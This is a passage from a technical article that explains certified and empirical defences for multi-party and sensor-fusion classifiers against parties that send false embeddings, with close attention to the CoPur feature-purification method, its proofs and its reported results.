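| User sits, sensors 1 and 2 lie | standing | sitting | same in both cases |
| User stands, sensors 3 and 4 lie | standing | sitting | same in both cases |

The server receives the same vector in the last two rows, so any label it gives is wrong in one of them. A coalition can create this confusion whenever it controls at least half of the blocks that differ. A server can therefore guarantee the right label against any q corrupted parties only if

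q < d/2

for every pair of possible cases with different labels.

This limit is exact. If every pair satisfies it and the server has a list of all possible honest vectors, the server can pick the vector that differs from the fewest received blocks. The true vector differs from at most q of them, and any vector with a different label differs from at least d − q, which is more than q, so the chosen vector has the correct label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. No real server has such a list, so practical defences usually tolerate fewer corrupted parties. The proof of the recovery theorem in *Supplemental Material for CoPur* uses the same count: if two honest vectors each differ from the received blocks for at most q of M parties, they agree on at least M − 2q blocks.

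Silent parties do less harm because the server can detect which blocks are missing. Each one reduces d by at most one, so with s silent parties the condition becomes 2q + s < d.

If all ten sensors hold the same information, d is 10 and the server can tolerate four corrupted sensors. Liu and colleagues note that the share it can tolerate approaches one half as the number of parties grows. If instead any finance company record can occur with any bank record, two applicants might differ only in the finance company's block. Then d is 1, and a single corrupted party can make one applicant look like the other.

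A two-party system can't tolerate a corrupted party, even if the parties' data overlap completely, because d, the smallest number of blocks that differ between any two cases with different labels, is at most 2. Most of the real vertical systems that Pang and colleagues counted have two parties, so they can't have a guarantee. With three or four parties, a server could tolerate at most one corrupted party, and only if d is at least 3.

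With the ten sensors, more corruption can be tolerated, but not for every activity. For the treadmill runner, perhaps only the watch's accelerometer and compass distinguish running from resting. Then d is 2, and even one corrupted watch sensor is too many to tolerate.

Counting d from test data would greatly overestimate it. Tiny variations in the readings make almost every block differ between any two recorded minutes, but the limit depends on whether an honest party could have sent the same block in both cases. The limit also applies only to guarantees, so a server that can't tell two cases apart can still be right most of the time by choosing the more common one.

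### Half of the sensors, in the classical theory

Research on sensor networks reached the figure of one half in a different way. The field calls a sensor that sends false data "Byzantine". *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) traces the term to a 1982 problem in which generals must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the others.

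In the simplest version, every sensor sends one bit to say whether a signal is present. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) calls the fusion centre "blind" if the bits give it no information, so that it can only go by how common the signal is. Let P_d be the probability that an honest sensor reports a signal that is there, and P_f the probability that it reports one that isn't. A fraction α of the sensors are corrupted. They change 0 to 1 with probability a, and 1 to 0 with probability b. The presence of a signal then changes the probability of receiving a 1 by

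(P_d − P_f)(1 − α(a + b))

*Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) derives that the centre learns nothing from the sensors' bits when the fraction of corrupted sensors, α, equals 1/(a + b), where a and b are the probabilities that a corrupted sensor flips a 0 and a 1. This means half of the sensors must be corrupted if the corrupted ones always flip their bits (a = b = 1), and all of them if they flip only half the time.

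For example, suppose honest sensors are right 90% of the time and 30% of the sensors always flip their readings. The centre receives a 1 from 66% of the sensors when there is a signal and from 34% when there isn't. With enough sensors, it can easily tell the two cases apart. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an earlier result that the probability of error can keep falling exponentially if and only if fewer than half of the sensors are Byzantine. That result describes large networks, whereas the d/2 limit applies to every single prediction.

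The threshold depends on what the coalition knows. The formula above assumes that each corrupted sensor knows only its own reading. If the coalition knows whether the signal is present, its members can always send the wrong bit. If honest sensors are right 90% of the time, the coalition then needs only about 44% of the network, because the centre receives a 1 from half of the sensors whether or not the signal is present. Marano, Matta and Tong also analysed Byzantine attacks on networks that detect a signal, according to *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013).

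According to *Distributed Inference with M-Ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, more detailed reports, in which sensors choose from a larger set of symbols, greatly improve security if corrupted sensors attack by swapping their own symbol for another. But a coalition that knows the truth can send the reports that honest sensors would send if the opposite were true. If it controls half of the network, the centre receives the same mixture of reports in either case and can't tell which is true, however detailed the reports are.

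Even when fewer than half the sensors are corrupted, the centre may not make the best use of its data. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that the best fusion rule requires knowing which sensors are corrupted and how often they flip their bits. The centre rarely has either piece of information.

All of this assumes that honest sensors are statistically identical and make independent errors, so that they are interchangeable. Different kinds of sensors, such as a phone's microphone and the sensors in a watch, are not.

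### When parties send predictions

Parties become more interchangeable if each sends its own probabilities for the labels instead of an embedding. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies such a system with n parties, up to f of which can send anything, where f is less than n/2. The server can use a trimmed mean, which discards the f highest and f lowest probabilities for each label and averages the rest.

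Staying close to the honest average doesn't guarantee the right label. If the honest average gives three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, an estimate of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 is very close but picks a different winner. The guarantee therefore depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two most probable labels in the honest average. Let v be the standard deviation of the parties' honest probabilities, for whichever label they disagree about most. The trimmed mean gives the same label as the honest average if

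margin ≥ 2v(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))), where κ = (6f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 17 parties, the margin has to be at least 1.85v to tolerate one liar and 5.6v to tolerate four. If v is 0.1, the leading label must be ahead by 19 percentage points for one liar and 56 for four. The method formally works for up to eight liars, but tolerating even four requires the honest parties to agree closely.

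The server can't check this condition during an attack because it doesn't see the honest probabilities, but it can use clean data to estimate how many cases meet it. For the loan server, a finance company may also have too few labelled cases to predict repayment on its own.

### Voting over random subsets of parties

A server can also take votes without asking each party for a prediction. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) presents a defence for images against an attacker who can change a few pixels to any value. Liu and colleagues adapted it from pixels to parties to compare it with *CoPur*. The server trains a model to predict from k of the M blocks, with the rest blanked out. At prediction time, it runs the model on many random subsets of k parties and takes a vote among the predictions.

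A corrupted party can only change the votes of subsets that include it. The share of subsets that contain at least one of q corrupted parties is

D = 1 − C(M − q, k)/C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parties from M. In the worst case, all of these subsets switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses D and the runner-up gains D, so the winner is safe if its lead is more than 2D. With two labels, it needs more than 0.5 + D of the votes.

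With ten sensors and k = 4, there are 210 subsets, and each sensor is in 84 of them, so D is 84/210 = 0.4. The winner therefore needs more than 90% of the votes to be guaranteed to survive one corrupted sensor. For example, if it wins by 190 to 20 and the corrupted sensor switches all 84 of its votes to the other side, the winner still leads by 106 to 104.

With two corrupted sensors, only 70 of the 210 subsets contain neither of them, so D is 0.67. The coalition can influence most of the votes, so even a unanimous result cannot be certified. The same is true with one corrupted party among four when k is 2, because that party is in half of the subsets.

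A smaller k makes it possible to tolerate more corrupted parties. The table gives the share of votes a label needs when there are ten parties and two labels.

| Blocks per vote (k) | One liar | Two liars | Three liars | Four liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 60% | over 70% | over 80% | over 90% |
| 2 | over 70% | over 88% | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | over 80% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
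| 4 | over 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At k = 1, the server can tolerate four corrupted parties, the general maximum for ten, but only if all ten votes agree. It also has to predict from one sensor at a time, so it can't use combinations such as a still phone and a moving wrist.

The treadmill runner can't get a certificate at k = 4. Even if every subset with at least one of the two watch sensors votes for "running", that gives only 140 of the 210 votes. This agrees with the d/2 limit, because only two blocks distinguish running from resting.

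This method works better on images. Levine and Feizi classified each handwritten digit by a vote over subsets of 45 of its 784 pixels, and the vote was still right about 97% of the time. Each pixel was in only 6% of the subsets, and half of the test images were certifiably safe against changes to eight pixels. A sensor is in 40% of the subsets at k = 4, and most systems have far too few parties to reduce that share without losing most of the data.

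One advantage of having few parties is that the server can try every subset. With ten sensors, it can run all 210, so the certificate is certain. An image has too many subsets to try, so the server has to sample them, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

The certificate is also useful during an attack. If the vote on the received blocks exceeds the threshold for q corrupted parties, and at most q blocks are false, then the label is the same one the honest blocks would have produced. That label can still be wrong, because the model can make mistakes on honest data.

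Marking an embedding block as missing is harder than marking a pixel as missing. Levine and Feizi store each grey pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, which add up to 1. A missing pixel is (0, 0), so the model can distinguish it from black. Embeddings have no such code, and the *CoPur* experiments fill missing blocks with zeros, which might also be a normal value. One remedy would be to add to each block a number that records whether the block is present.

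Liu and colleagues also object that the server needs to know how many parties are corrupted to choose k, and that the vote can differ from the ordinary model's prediction even without an attack. Their tests use k = 2 for the four parties with photograph data and k = 4 for the ten sensors, after tuning on held-out data. The first setting rules out any certificate, and the second allows one for at most a single corrupted party. Their accuracy figures therefore show how the method performs against particular attacks, but give little information about the certificates it could offer with a smaller k.

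*MMCert* (2024) extends this kind of voting to models that combine several types of input, such as images and sound, and reports better results than randomized ablation. The method takes a vote among predictions made on random samples of the combined input. If every sample includes some of the sound, a party that falsifies the whole recording affects every vote. The method is therefore better suited to defending against an attacker who changes a few pixels and a few moments of sound than against one who controls an entire party.

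### Giving each party one vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into separate groups and train an independent small model on each group. The small models then vote. A corrupted feature can change only one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The number of corrupted features that the prediction can tolerate is therefore

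r = ⌊lead/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the lead counts as one vote smaller if a tie would go to the other label. Suppose each of ten sensors has its own model and "sitting" wins by 8 to 2. The result is safe against two liars, or three if ties go to "sitting".

Unlike randomized ablation, this method also covers attacks during training. Other certificates against poisoned data typically hold only if an attacker tampers with 1% of the training cases or less. A dishonest sensor can tamper with its own readings in every case, but with this method that ruins only one model. The guarantee would cover the two dishonest parties in the ten-party *BadVFL* test whenever the lead is more than four votes. The method requires correct labels, which is reasonable if the bank supplies them, and it doesn't allow the parties to train their local models through a shared fusion model.

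With three or more labels, a run-off can improve the guarantee. Suppose ten models give A four votes, B three and C three. A leads by only one vote, so plain voting can't guarantee the result against even one liar. In the run-off, all ten models choose between the top two labels. If the models that voted for B or C all have A as their second choice, A wins 7 to 3 against either rival. A would then still win if one model lied, provided ties go to A.

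In tests on tabular data, half of the weather predictions were correct and safe against four corrupted features out of 128, compared with one for randomized ablation. For house prices, the figures were three and one corrupted features out of 352. Overall accuracy was similar for the two methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd used these datasets as stand-ins for data split between parties, but they assigned features to the models at random. A party with 46 features could then have at least one in every model and control every vote. To count corrupted parties instead of features, the server has to keep all of a party's features in one model.

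That leaves at most ten votes for ten sensors, and a weak sensor can do harm because each wrong vote cancels a correct one. The models also can't use interactions between features in different groups. Pairing the sensors would restore some of these interactions, but even a unanimous vote of five pairs is safe against only two corrupted sensors, compared with four for ten separate sensors.

Losing interactions may matter little on average, since averaging separate sensor models worked slightly better than joining the features in Vaizman and colleagues' study. Groups can also overlap. Finding exactly how many corrupted parties can be tolerated is then computationally hard in general, but with ten parties a server could check every coalition.

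### Why noise doesn't protect against a false block

Randomized smoothing also uses a vote, but over noisy copies of the full vector. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 copies in *CoPur*. If an attacker moves the vector only slightly, the noisy copies of the original and altered vectors largely overlap, so the votes can't differ by much.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and r the total distance that the attacker moves the vector. No label's share of the votes can change by more than

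2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For r = 0.5σ, the limit is 20 percentage points, and for r = σ it is 38. A label with 90% of the votes would therefore survive either change. For r = 10σ, the limit is almost exactly 100 points, which protects nothing.

An attacker who can send any numbers can always exceed the distance that the noise covers. More noise helps only up to a point, because it also hides the honest blocks. Liu and colleagues note that smoothing offers no guarantee for missing blocks either. They also tested an idealised version in which the server knows which blocks are false and adds noise only to those, though a real server with that knowledge would do better to ignore the false blocks.

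Limiting the range of the numbers bounds how far a corrupted party can move its block, but the noise needed to cover that distance is still too large. Suppose each block has 32 numbers and the server clips them to between −1 and 1. One party can still move its block by up to 2√32, or about 11.3, so the noise would need a standard deviation of around 11 on every number. That much noise would hide ordinary differences between honest embeddings, unless many other blocks differed by nearly their full range.

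*SAGG* (2026) gives a certificate for small changes without noise. It applies to models that process each type of input separately and then add up the resulting scores. Let L be the most that the scores can change when one type of input moves by a distance of 1. If only that input changes, the label is safe for any distance below

margin/(2L)

where the margin is the gap between the top two scores. With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the attacker has to move the input by at least 0.75. L includes a limit on how strongly the local model reacts to its raw data. A party that makes up its embedding bypasses the local model, so the server would have to calculate L from the fusion model alone. Even then, an unlimited change to one block is outside the certificate.

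### Training on every possible coalition

Models need some preparation for attacks, such as adversarial training. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tested models with three types of input on recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment. Corrupting one input could mislead standard models even when the other two contained enough information for the right answer.

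The corrupted parties aren't known in advance, so the server has to prepare for every possible coalition of them. With ten sensors, up to three of them corrupted, there are 175 possible coalitions. With 17 parties, up to four of them corrupted, there are 3,213. The server has to find harmful blocks to train on for each coalition.

Liu and colleagues tried two versions of adversarial training. Standard training alters the whole combined vector. Block-wise training picks a random party for each training case and alters only that party's block, which is closer to the real attack but never includes two corrupted parties at once. Both versions are given the attacker's target label, yet on the sensor data both left the server less accurate under targeted attack than no defence did. One possible reason is that every attack in training pushes the model away from the correct label, so the model may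 learn to treat a large push towards a label as evidence against it. A new attack could exploit this by pushing in the opposite direction.

For ten sensors, the main obstacle is that a block can take unlimited values, and each search finds only one harmful combination. A model that withstands that combination may still fail against others. The number of coalitions is a smaller problem. At the 30 gradient steps per attack that Liu and colleagues use, attacking all 1,721 training cases with all 175 coalitions takes about nine million steps. Repeating this throughout training takes a lot of computation but is possible with small models.

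Dhasade and colleagues have an easier task because their parties send probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They sample a few coalitions at each training step instead of trying them all. Their fusion model applies the same small network to every party's probabilities and averages the outputs, so the order of the parties doesn't matter. At prediction time, they replace the average with a trimmed mean.

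In tests with 17 parties, four of them corrupted, adversarial training alone raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 47.4% to 65.1%. Trimming alone raised it to 67.0%, and the two combined raised it to 68.0%. The combination raised accuracy from 46.0% to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, but by only about one point on news articles. Using more search steps in the test attack than in training didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that the training attacks were strong enough. The same design wouldn't work on the ten sensors' embeddings, because one network can't process blocks whose numbers mean different things.

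A server with different kinds of data also has to decide how to divide its training effort among them. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the same attack does more damage through some types of input than others, and recommends taking this into account. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes research in which training against attacks on one type of input made a model easier to attack through another. To remedy this, the researchers trained on attacks against several types of input.

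## Recovering the honest embeddings

The server can estimate what the dishonest parties would have sent if they were honest, and predict from that estimate. Liu and colleagues call this feature purification in *CoPur*. Voting, noise and adversarial training, by contrast, leave the false input in place and try to limit the damage. Feature purification relies on the correlations between blocks. For example, if the blocks from nine sensors indicate that the phone's owner is sitting at a desk, only some values of the tenth are plausible.

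### Learning which blocks go together

The server first trains an autoencoder on the embeddings of past cases, which it assumes are honest. An encoder E compresses each combined embedding into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder D expands the list back to full length. Training makes the reconstructions as close as possible to the originals:

min over E and D of ‖H − D(E(H))‖

where H has one column for each training case and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

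The short list can't store every possible vector, so the autoencoder learns to reproduce the vectors that occur in training and does badly on others. For the NUS-WIDE photographs, each of the four parties sends 60 numbers, and the autoencoder compresses these 240 numbers to 150. A combined embedding is plausible if the autoencoder reproduces it exactly, so that D(E(l)) = l. A phone block recorded while the user is walking and an audio block recorded while the user is asleep may each look normal, but together they should be implausible.

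The server then trains the fusion model on the reconstructed embeddings, because these are what the model will receive when it makes predictions.

### Why one pass through the autoencoder is not enough

The simplest defence is to run the received vector through the autoencoder once and predict from the output. Several earlier defences for images use this method, called manifold projection ("manifold" is the mathematical name for a smooth set such as the plausible vectors). It moves the received vector to a plausible one nearby, but the result can still be far from the honest vector.

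Suppose five identical sensors measure the same quantity, so the plausible vectors are those with five equal numbers. The true value is 1, but two corrupted sensors report 9, so the server receives 1, 1, 1, 9, 9. Projection picks the plausible vector with the smallest sum of squared differences from these numbers, and each entry of that vector is their mean, 4.2. If the two sensors report 9,000 instead, the mean is about 3,601.

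Liu and colleagues show that this happens whenever the plausible vectors form a linear subspace. The received vector is the honest vector plus a change e. Projection removes the part of e that points away from the subspace and keeps the part that lies along it, so the error grows in proportion to the size of e.

### Contradicting as few parties as possible

Projection ignores the fact that the lie affects only a few blocks. CoPur uses this by looking for a plausible vector that contradicts as few parties as possible:

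min over l of Σ_i 1{l_i ≠ h_i}, with D(E(l)) = l

Here h_i is the block that party i sent, l_i is the server's estimate of the honest block, and 1{l_i ≠ h_i} is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For the five sensors, a value of 1 contradicts two sensors, 9 contradicts three, and any other value contradicts all five, so the server chooses 1.

This counting problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large versions of it quickly. With ten sensors, a server could still try all 175 coalitions of up to three and check whether the remaining blocks fit a plausible vector. The main difficulty is that real embeddings never fit exactly, so every party would count as contradicted.

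Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a sum of distances:

min over l of Σ_i ‖l_i − h_i‖, with D(E(l)) = l

The distances aren't squared, and this makes a large difference.

| Server's estimate | Sensors it contradicts | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 | 16 |
| 4.2 | 5 | 76.8 | 19.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 192 | 24 |

The sum of distances is smallest at 1, the median. It would still be smallest at 1 if the liars reported 9,000, because moving the estimate up by one unit brings it closer to two sensors but further from three.

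CoPur compares whole plausible vectors rather than taking a direct median of the embeddings, which would be meaningless. The server compares the watch's block and the audio block each with the block that the candidate vector predicts for that party, never with each other.

If a party sends nothing, the server leaves that party out of the sum and fills the gap with the plausible vector that fits the other blocks, instead of using zeros.

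### Allowing for an imperfect autoencoder

No trained autoencoder reproduces honest embeddings exactly, so the version of the problem that the server actually solves allows a total reconstruction error of δ:

min over l of Σ_i ‖l_i − h_i‖, with Σ_i ‖[D(E(l)) − l]_i‖ ≤ δ

The first sum covers the parties that reported, and the second covers all of them. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the server solves this in two stages:

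1. It searches among the autoencoder's outputs for the one with the smallest sum of distances from the received blocks, using at most 100 steps of gradient descent.
2. Starting from that output, it adjusts the estimate directly for about ten more steps. A penalty of 1,000 times the reconstruction error takes the place of the strict limit δ.

The server then runs the estimate through the autoencoder once more and gives the result to the fusion model.

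The proofs about CoPur concern the best solution, and gradient descent may not find it within 110 steps.

Liu and colleagues doubt that it would work here to take the seemingly easier approach of training a network to turn corrupted embeddings directly into honest ones, because the network would have to learn every combination of corrupted parties with changes of any size. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a reconstruction network gave partial protection against an attacker who could make only limited changes.

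### When recovery is exact

Liu and colleagues prove that the sum of distances recovers the honest vector exactly if the honest vector is plausible and the parties' data overlap enough. Let v be the difference between any two vectors that the decoder can produce, and v_i its part for party i. The server can tolerate any q corrupted parties, with lies of any size, if

Σ_{i not in A} ‖v_i‖ > Σ_{i in A} ‖v_i‖

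for every such v and every group A of q reporting parties. In other words, no q parties may account for half or more of the difference between two plausible vectors.

The proof is short. Start with the honest vector as the estimate and switch to some other plausible vector. An honest party's block matched the first estimate perfectly, so its distance rises from 0 to ‖v_i‖. A corrupted party's distance may fall, but by the triangle inequality it can't fall by more than ‖v_i‖. The total therefore changes by at least

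Σ_{honest} ‖v_i‖ − Σ_{corrupted} ‖v_i‖

which the condition makes positive. Every other plausible vector has a larger total, so the honest vector is the unique solution. The size of the lie drops out of the calculation, which is why an attacker gains nothing from sending enormous values.

For the five identical sensors, all five parts of v are the same size. The server recovers the true embeddings if two sensors send false ones, because those two account for only two-fifths of the difference, but it may fail if three do, because they account for three-fifths. If all the corrupted parties send nothing, recovery only requires that any two plausible vectors differ in at least one block that the server received.

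The condition implies the d/2 limit on any defence, but it is stricter because it depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their number. Suppose three sensors measure the same movement in different units, so their honest readings are always in the ratio 1 to 2 to 10. The true readings are 1, 2 and 10, but the third sensor sends 500. The true vector differs from the received readings only at the third sensor, by 490. The vector 50, 100, 500 differs at the first two sensors, by 49 and 98, a total of 147. Minimising the sum of distances therefore selects this false vector, even though choosing the vector that differs at the fewest sensors would recover the true one.

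Dividing each block by its usual size would fix this example, because the readings would become 1, 1 and 50 and the server would choose 1. The objective in *CoPur* adds up the distances without scaling them, so a party whose embedding normally varies a lot has more influence over the estimate.

### Why the condition is hard to check

A bank can't tell from its autoencoder how many corrupted parties it can tolerate. The condition must hold for every pair of vectors the decoder can produce, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Testing pairs from the training data might reveal a failure, but it can't rule out a failure in another pair.

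Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler test for decoders whose last layer is linear. Let W be that layer's weights. The difference between any two outputs then has the form Wz for some list of numbers z, so it is enough to find the smallest share of such a difference that lies outside q blocks:

c_q(W) = min over A and z of Σ_{i not in A} ‖[Wz]_i‖ / Σ_i ‖[Wz]_i‖

If c_q(W) is more than 0.5, the server can tolerate q corrupted parties. When the parties are identical and 10% of them are corrupted, c_q(W) is 0.9. Liu and colleagues could calculate it only in extreme cases like this one. There is an algorithm for a related quantity, which covers the case where each party sends one number, but it is very slow, and Liu and colleagues leave extending it to blocks for future work.

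They therefore don't state how many corrupted parties the theorem covers in either of their experiments, although the paper's title calls the method certifiably robust. A rough count of dimensions suggests the number is small. Suppose the autoencoder for the photographs were linear and used all 150 of its compressed numbers. Making two plausible vectors agree on the first two parties' blocks imposes 120 conditions, which leaves at least 30 free directions. So some plausible vectors differ only in the third and fourth blocks, and exact recovery can't be guaranteed against even one corrupted party.

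The ten sensors each send a block of 32 numbers, and the autoencoder again compresses all 320 to 150. Requiring two plausible vectors to agree on four blocks imposes 128 conditions and leaves at least 22 free directions, so some plausible vectors differ in only the other six blocks. Exact recovery could therefore be guaranteed against at most two corrupted sensors.

This count suggests that the compressed length matters. A shorter compressed list would leave fewer plausible vectors for an attacker to imitate, but would reproduce honest embeddings less accurately. The count doesn't show that CoPur fails in practice, because the real autoencoders aren't linear and honest embeddings may occupy only a small part of what they can produce.

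### How errors in the autoencoder affect the guarantee

With an imperfect autoencoder, the server can only recover the honest vector approximately. Liu and colleagues require that, for any two decoder outputs more than a distance Δ apart,

Σ_{i not in A} ‖v_i‖ − Σ_{i in A} ‖v_i‖ > 2δ

If this holds for every group A of q parties, the vector the server gives to the fusion model is within Δ of the one it would have given without an attack.

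For the five identical sensors, suppose two decoder outputs differ by c at each sensor. If one sensor sends a corrupted embedding, the left side of the condition is 4c − c = 3c, so the condition holds when c exceeds 2δ/3. If two do, the left side is 3c − 2c = c, so c must exceed 2δ. Each sensor's estimate can be off by three times as much with two corrupted embeddings as with one.

A small error in the embedding can still change the label if the case is close to the boundary between two labels. To rule this out, the server would need a fusion model whose prediction can't change within a distance Δ, which it could get, for example, through randomized smoothing. Because Δ is limited, smoothing is better suited to this purpose than to defending directly against false blocks. Liu and colleagues found that smoothing changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases, and their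 reported results don't use it.

The guarantee also assumes that the autoencoder can reproduce the honest embedding of the current case, which may not be true if the case is unusual. For example, if someone's training data contains no treadmill runs, a watch that detects running is implausible alongside a phone that detects no movement, and purification may replace the watch's correct readings with those of someone at rest.

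### Results against one lying party

Liu and colleagues compared CoPur with seven alternatives. In the targeted test, a single party carries out the gradient-descent attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and the last column gives accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE, attacked | ExtraSensory, attacked | ExtraSensory, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 40.4 ± 16.9 | 83.5 |
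| Adversarial training | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 19.8 ± 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Block-wise adversarial training | 7.3 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 80.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3 | 42.4 ± 17.9 | 83.6 |
| Smoothing of the false block only | 48.7 ± 10.1 | 42.0 ± 17.8 | 83.7 |
| Randomized ablation | 65.3 ± 5.3 | 59.6 ± 27.5 | 82.2 |
| Manifold projection | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 53.6 ± 35.7 | 86.2 |
| CoPur | 83.7 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 5.0 | 85.7 |

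CoPur has the highest robust accuracy on both datasets. On the sensor data, CoPur and the other method that uses the autoencoder also have slightly higher ordinary accuracy than the undefended server. The researchers think the autoencoder helps by removing some of the small errors in the readings.

On the photographs, though, projection alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and CoPur's more elaborate search adds 2.4 points. On the sensor data, CoPur beats projection by 25 points on average, but projection's accuracy varies widely between runs. Three runs with accuracies of 74%, 74% and 12% would give almost exactly the average and spread in the table. If the real runs were like this, projection usually came within about five points of CoPur and occasionally failed badly.

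The supplement also compares the recovered embeddings with the honest ones. When the fourth party reversed the sign of its block and multiplied it by ten, CoPur's estimate was closer to the honest embedding than projection's on almost all of the first 1,000 test photographs. This is better evidence of purification than accuracy alone, because a fusion model can give the right label from a poor estimate.

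### When other parties fall silent

The researchers repeated the targeted attack on the sensor data with one or two other parties sending nothing.

| Silent parties | No defence | Randomized ablation | Projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 59.6% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
| Audio | 38.3% | 60.3% | 52.6% | 79.1% |
| Audio and phone state | 36.0% | 59.7% | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Audio and phone accelerometer | 25.2% | 61.0% | 65.6% | 71.6% |

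Projection improves by more than 20 points with two fewer honest sources, but it makes little sense for their loss to cause the improvement. The spread of its results also falls from 36 points to 8, so projection probably improves because no runs failed.

CoPur's accuracy falls noticeably only when the phone's accelerometer sends nothing. That sensor holds more information about sitting than the phone's battery and ringer do, so without it the server has less to compare with the corrupted embeddings.

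With four parties, one silent party is a much greater loss. When the first party is silent and the fourth attacks, CoPur classifies 71.8% of the photographs correctly and projection 70.7%, a difference well within the spread of the results. Smoothing's accuracy falls from 41.8% to 5.1%, about as low as with no defence.

Missing embeddings do little damage when the rest are uncorrupted. With audio and phone state missing, the undefended server is still right on 83.2% of the minutes, and CoPur is right on 85.5%.

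### Flipped signs and larger coalitions

Feature flipping is hard for projection to correct. If the five identical sensors should all report 1 and two of them send −10, the mean is −3.4, so projection gets even the sign wrong. The corrupted embedding points in exactly the opposite direction to an honest one, so much of the corruption lies along the plausible vectors and survives the projection.

In the following tests, one party multiplies its embedding by −10. The figures are again robust accuracy in percent.

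| Defence | NUS-WIDE, party 4 flips | Same, party 1 silent | ExtraSensory, party 10 flips | Same, parties 1 and 7 silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 61.7 | 69.6 | 60.1 |
| Adversarial training | 80.8 | 69.2 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Block-wise adversarial training | 80.8 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| Randomized smoothing | 68.8 | 62.8 | 70.4 | 60.4 |
| Smoothing of the false block only | 70.8 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 60.4 |
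| Randomized ablation | 77.2 | 73.6 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Manifold projection | 64.3 | 52.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| CoPur | 82.1 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 80.1 |

On the photographs, projection leaves the server less accurate than no defence. Adversarial training does far better here than against targeted attacks and comes within 1.3 points of CoPur. Its two versions have identical accuracies and spreads in both photograph tests, which may be a copying error. CoPur's clearest advantage is on the sensor data with two parties silent, where it leads the next-best defence by ten points.

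The researchers also had up to four of the ten sensors flip their embeddings at once. CoPur's accuracy stayed very high with three sensors flipping and fell with four, though it remained well ahead of the alternatives. Adversarial training deteriorated sharply with more than two. When three sensors flipped their embeddings and increased their multiplier from 1 to 20, the other defences got much worse, while CoPur stayed far ahead.

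These results are encouraging, but the coalition was easy to defend against. It consisted of the audio, phone state, environment and time-of-day parties, leaving the accelerometers, gyroscope, magnetometer, compass and location honest. An attacker choosing parties for their influence would probably start with the motion sensors. The liars also didn't coordinate, and no targeted test had more than one liar.

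### Attacks designed for the purifier

In Liu and colleagues' description, the targeted attack computes its gradient through the fusion model f but not through the purifier. They also chose the sensor attack's step size and number of steps so that it would succeed against the undefended server. The attacker therefore looks for a block that would fool a server without purification, and such a block may be very implausible.

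An adaptive attack would include the purifier, P, in its objective:

min over h_adv of ℓ( f(P(h_adv, h_benign)), y^A )

This is harder to solve because every step of the attack requires another purification, but a test is still feasible. If one purification takes three seconds, 50 steps on each of the 1,000 photographs would take about 42 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to calculate the gradients. The same caution applies to the figures for projection, which would be easy to include in the gradient because it is a single pass through a neural network.

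Some image defences also lack adaptive tests. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) notes that some purification methods that use image generators don't support gradient calculations, and that their designers didn't test them against adaptive attacks. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) points out that specialised attacks often break defences that have no proof. CoPur has a proof, but nobody has checked whether the proof's condition holds for these systems, so CoPur needs adaptive tests just as much.

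An attacker can also use the theorem as a guide. Suppose the coalition picks a plausible vector l' that has the target label, and each member sends its own block of l'. The honest vector l* now contradicts the coalition, while l' contradicts the honest parties. The server prefers l' to l* if

Σ_{honest} ‖l'_i − l*_i‖ < Σ_{corrupted} ‖l'_i − l*_i‖

So the best corrupted embeddings come from a case that has the target label but looks almost the same as the real one to the honest parties. Coordination helps here because the members' blocks have to belong to the same l'. If three sensors imitate three different moments, their embeddings are inconsistent with one another as well as with those of the honest sensors.

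If a false block fits the honest blocks perfectly, purification leaves it unchanged. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* includes a theorem that, when there is no attack, purification returns an honest vector within the tolerance δ unchanged. This is because the received vector is itself an allowed solution, and its distance from itself is zero. The same argument applies to a false vector within the tolerance. In the loan example, if the finance company's records can occur with almost any bank record, an invented record is plausible and the server accepts it unchanged.

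### Tests by other groups

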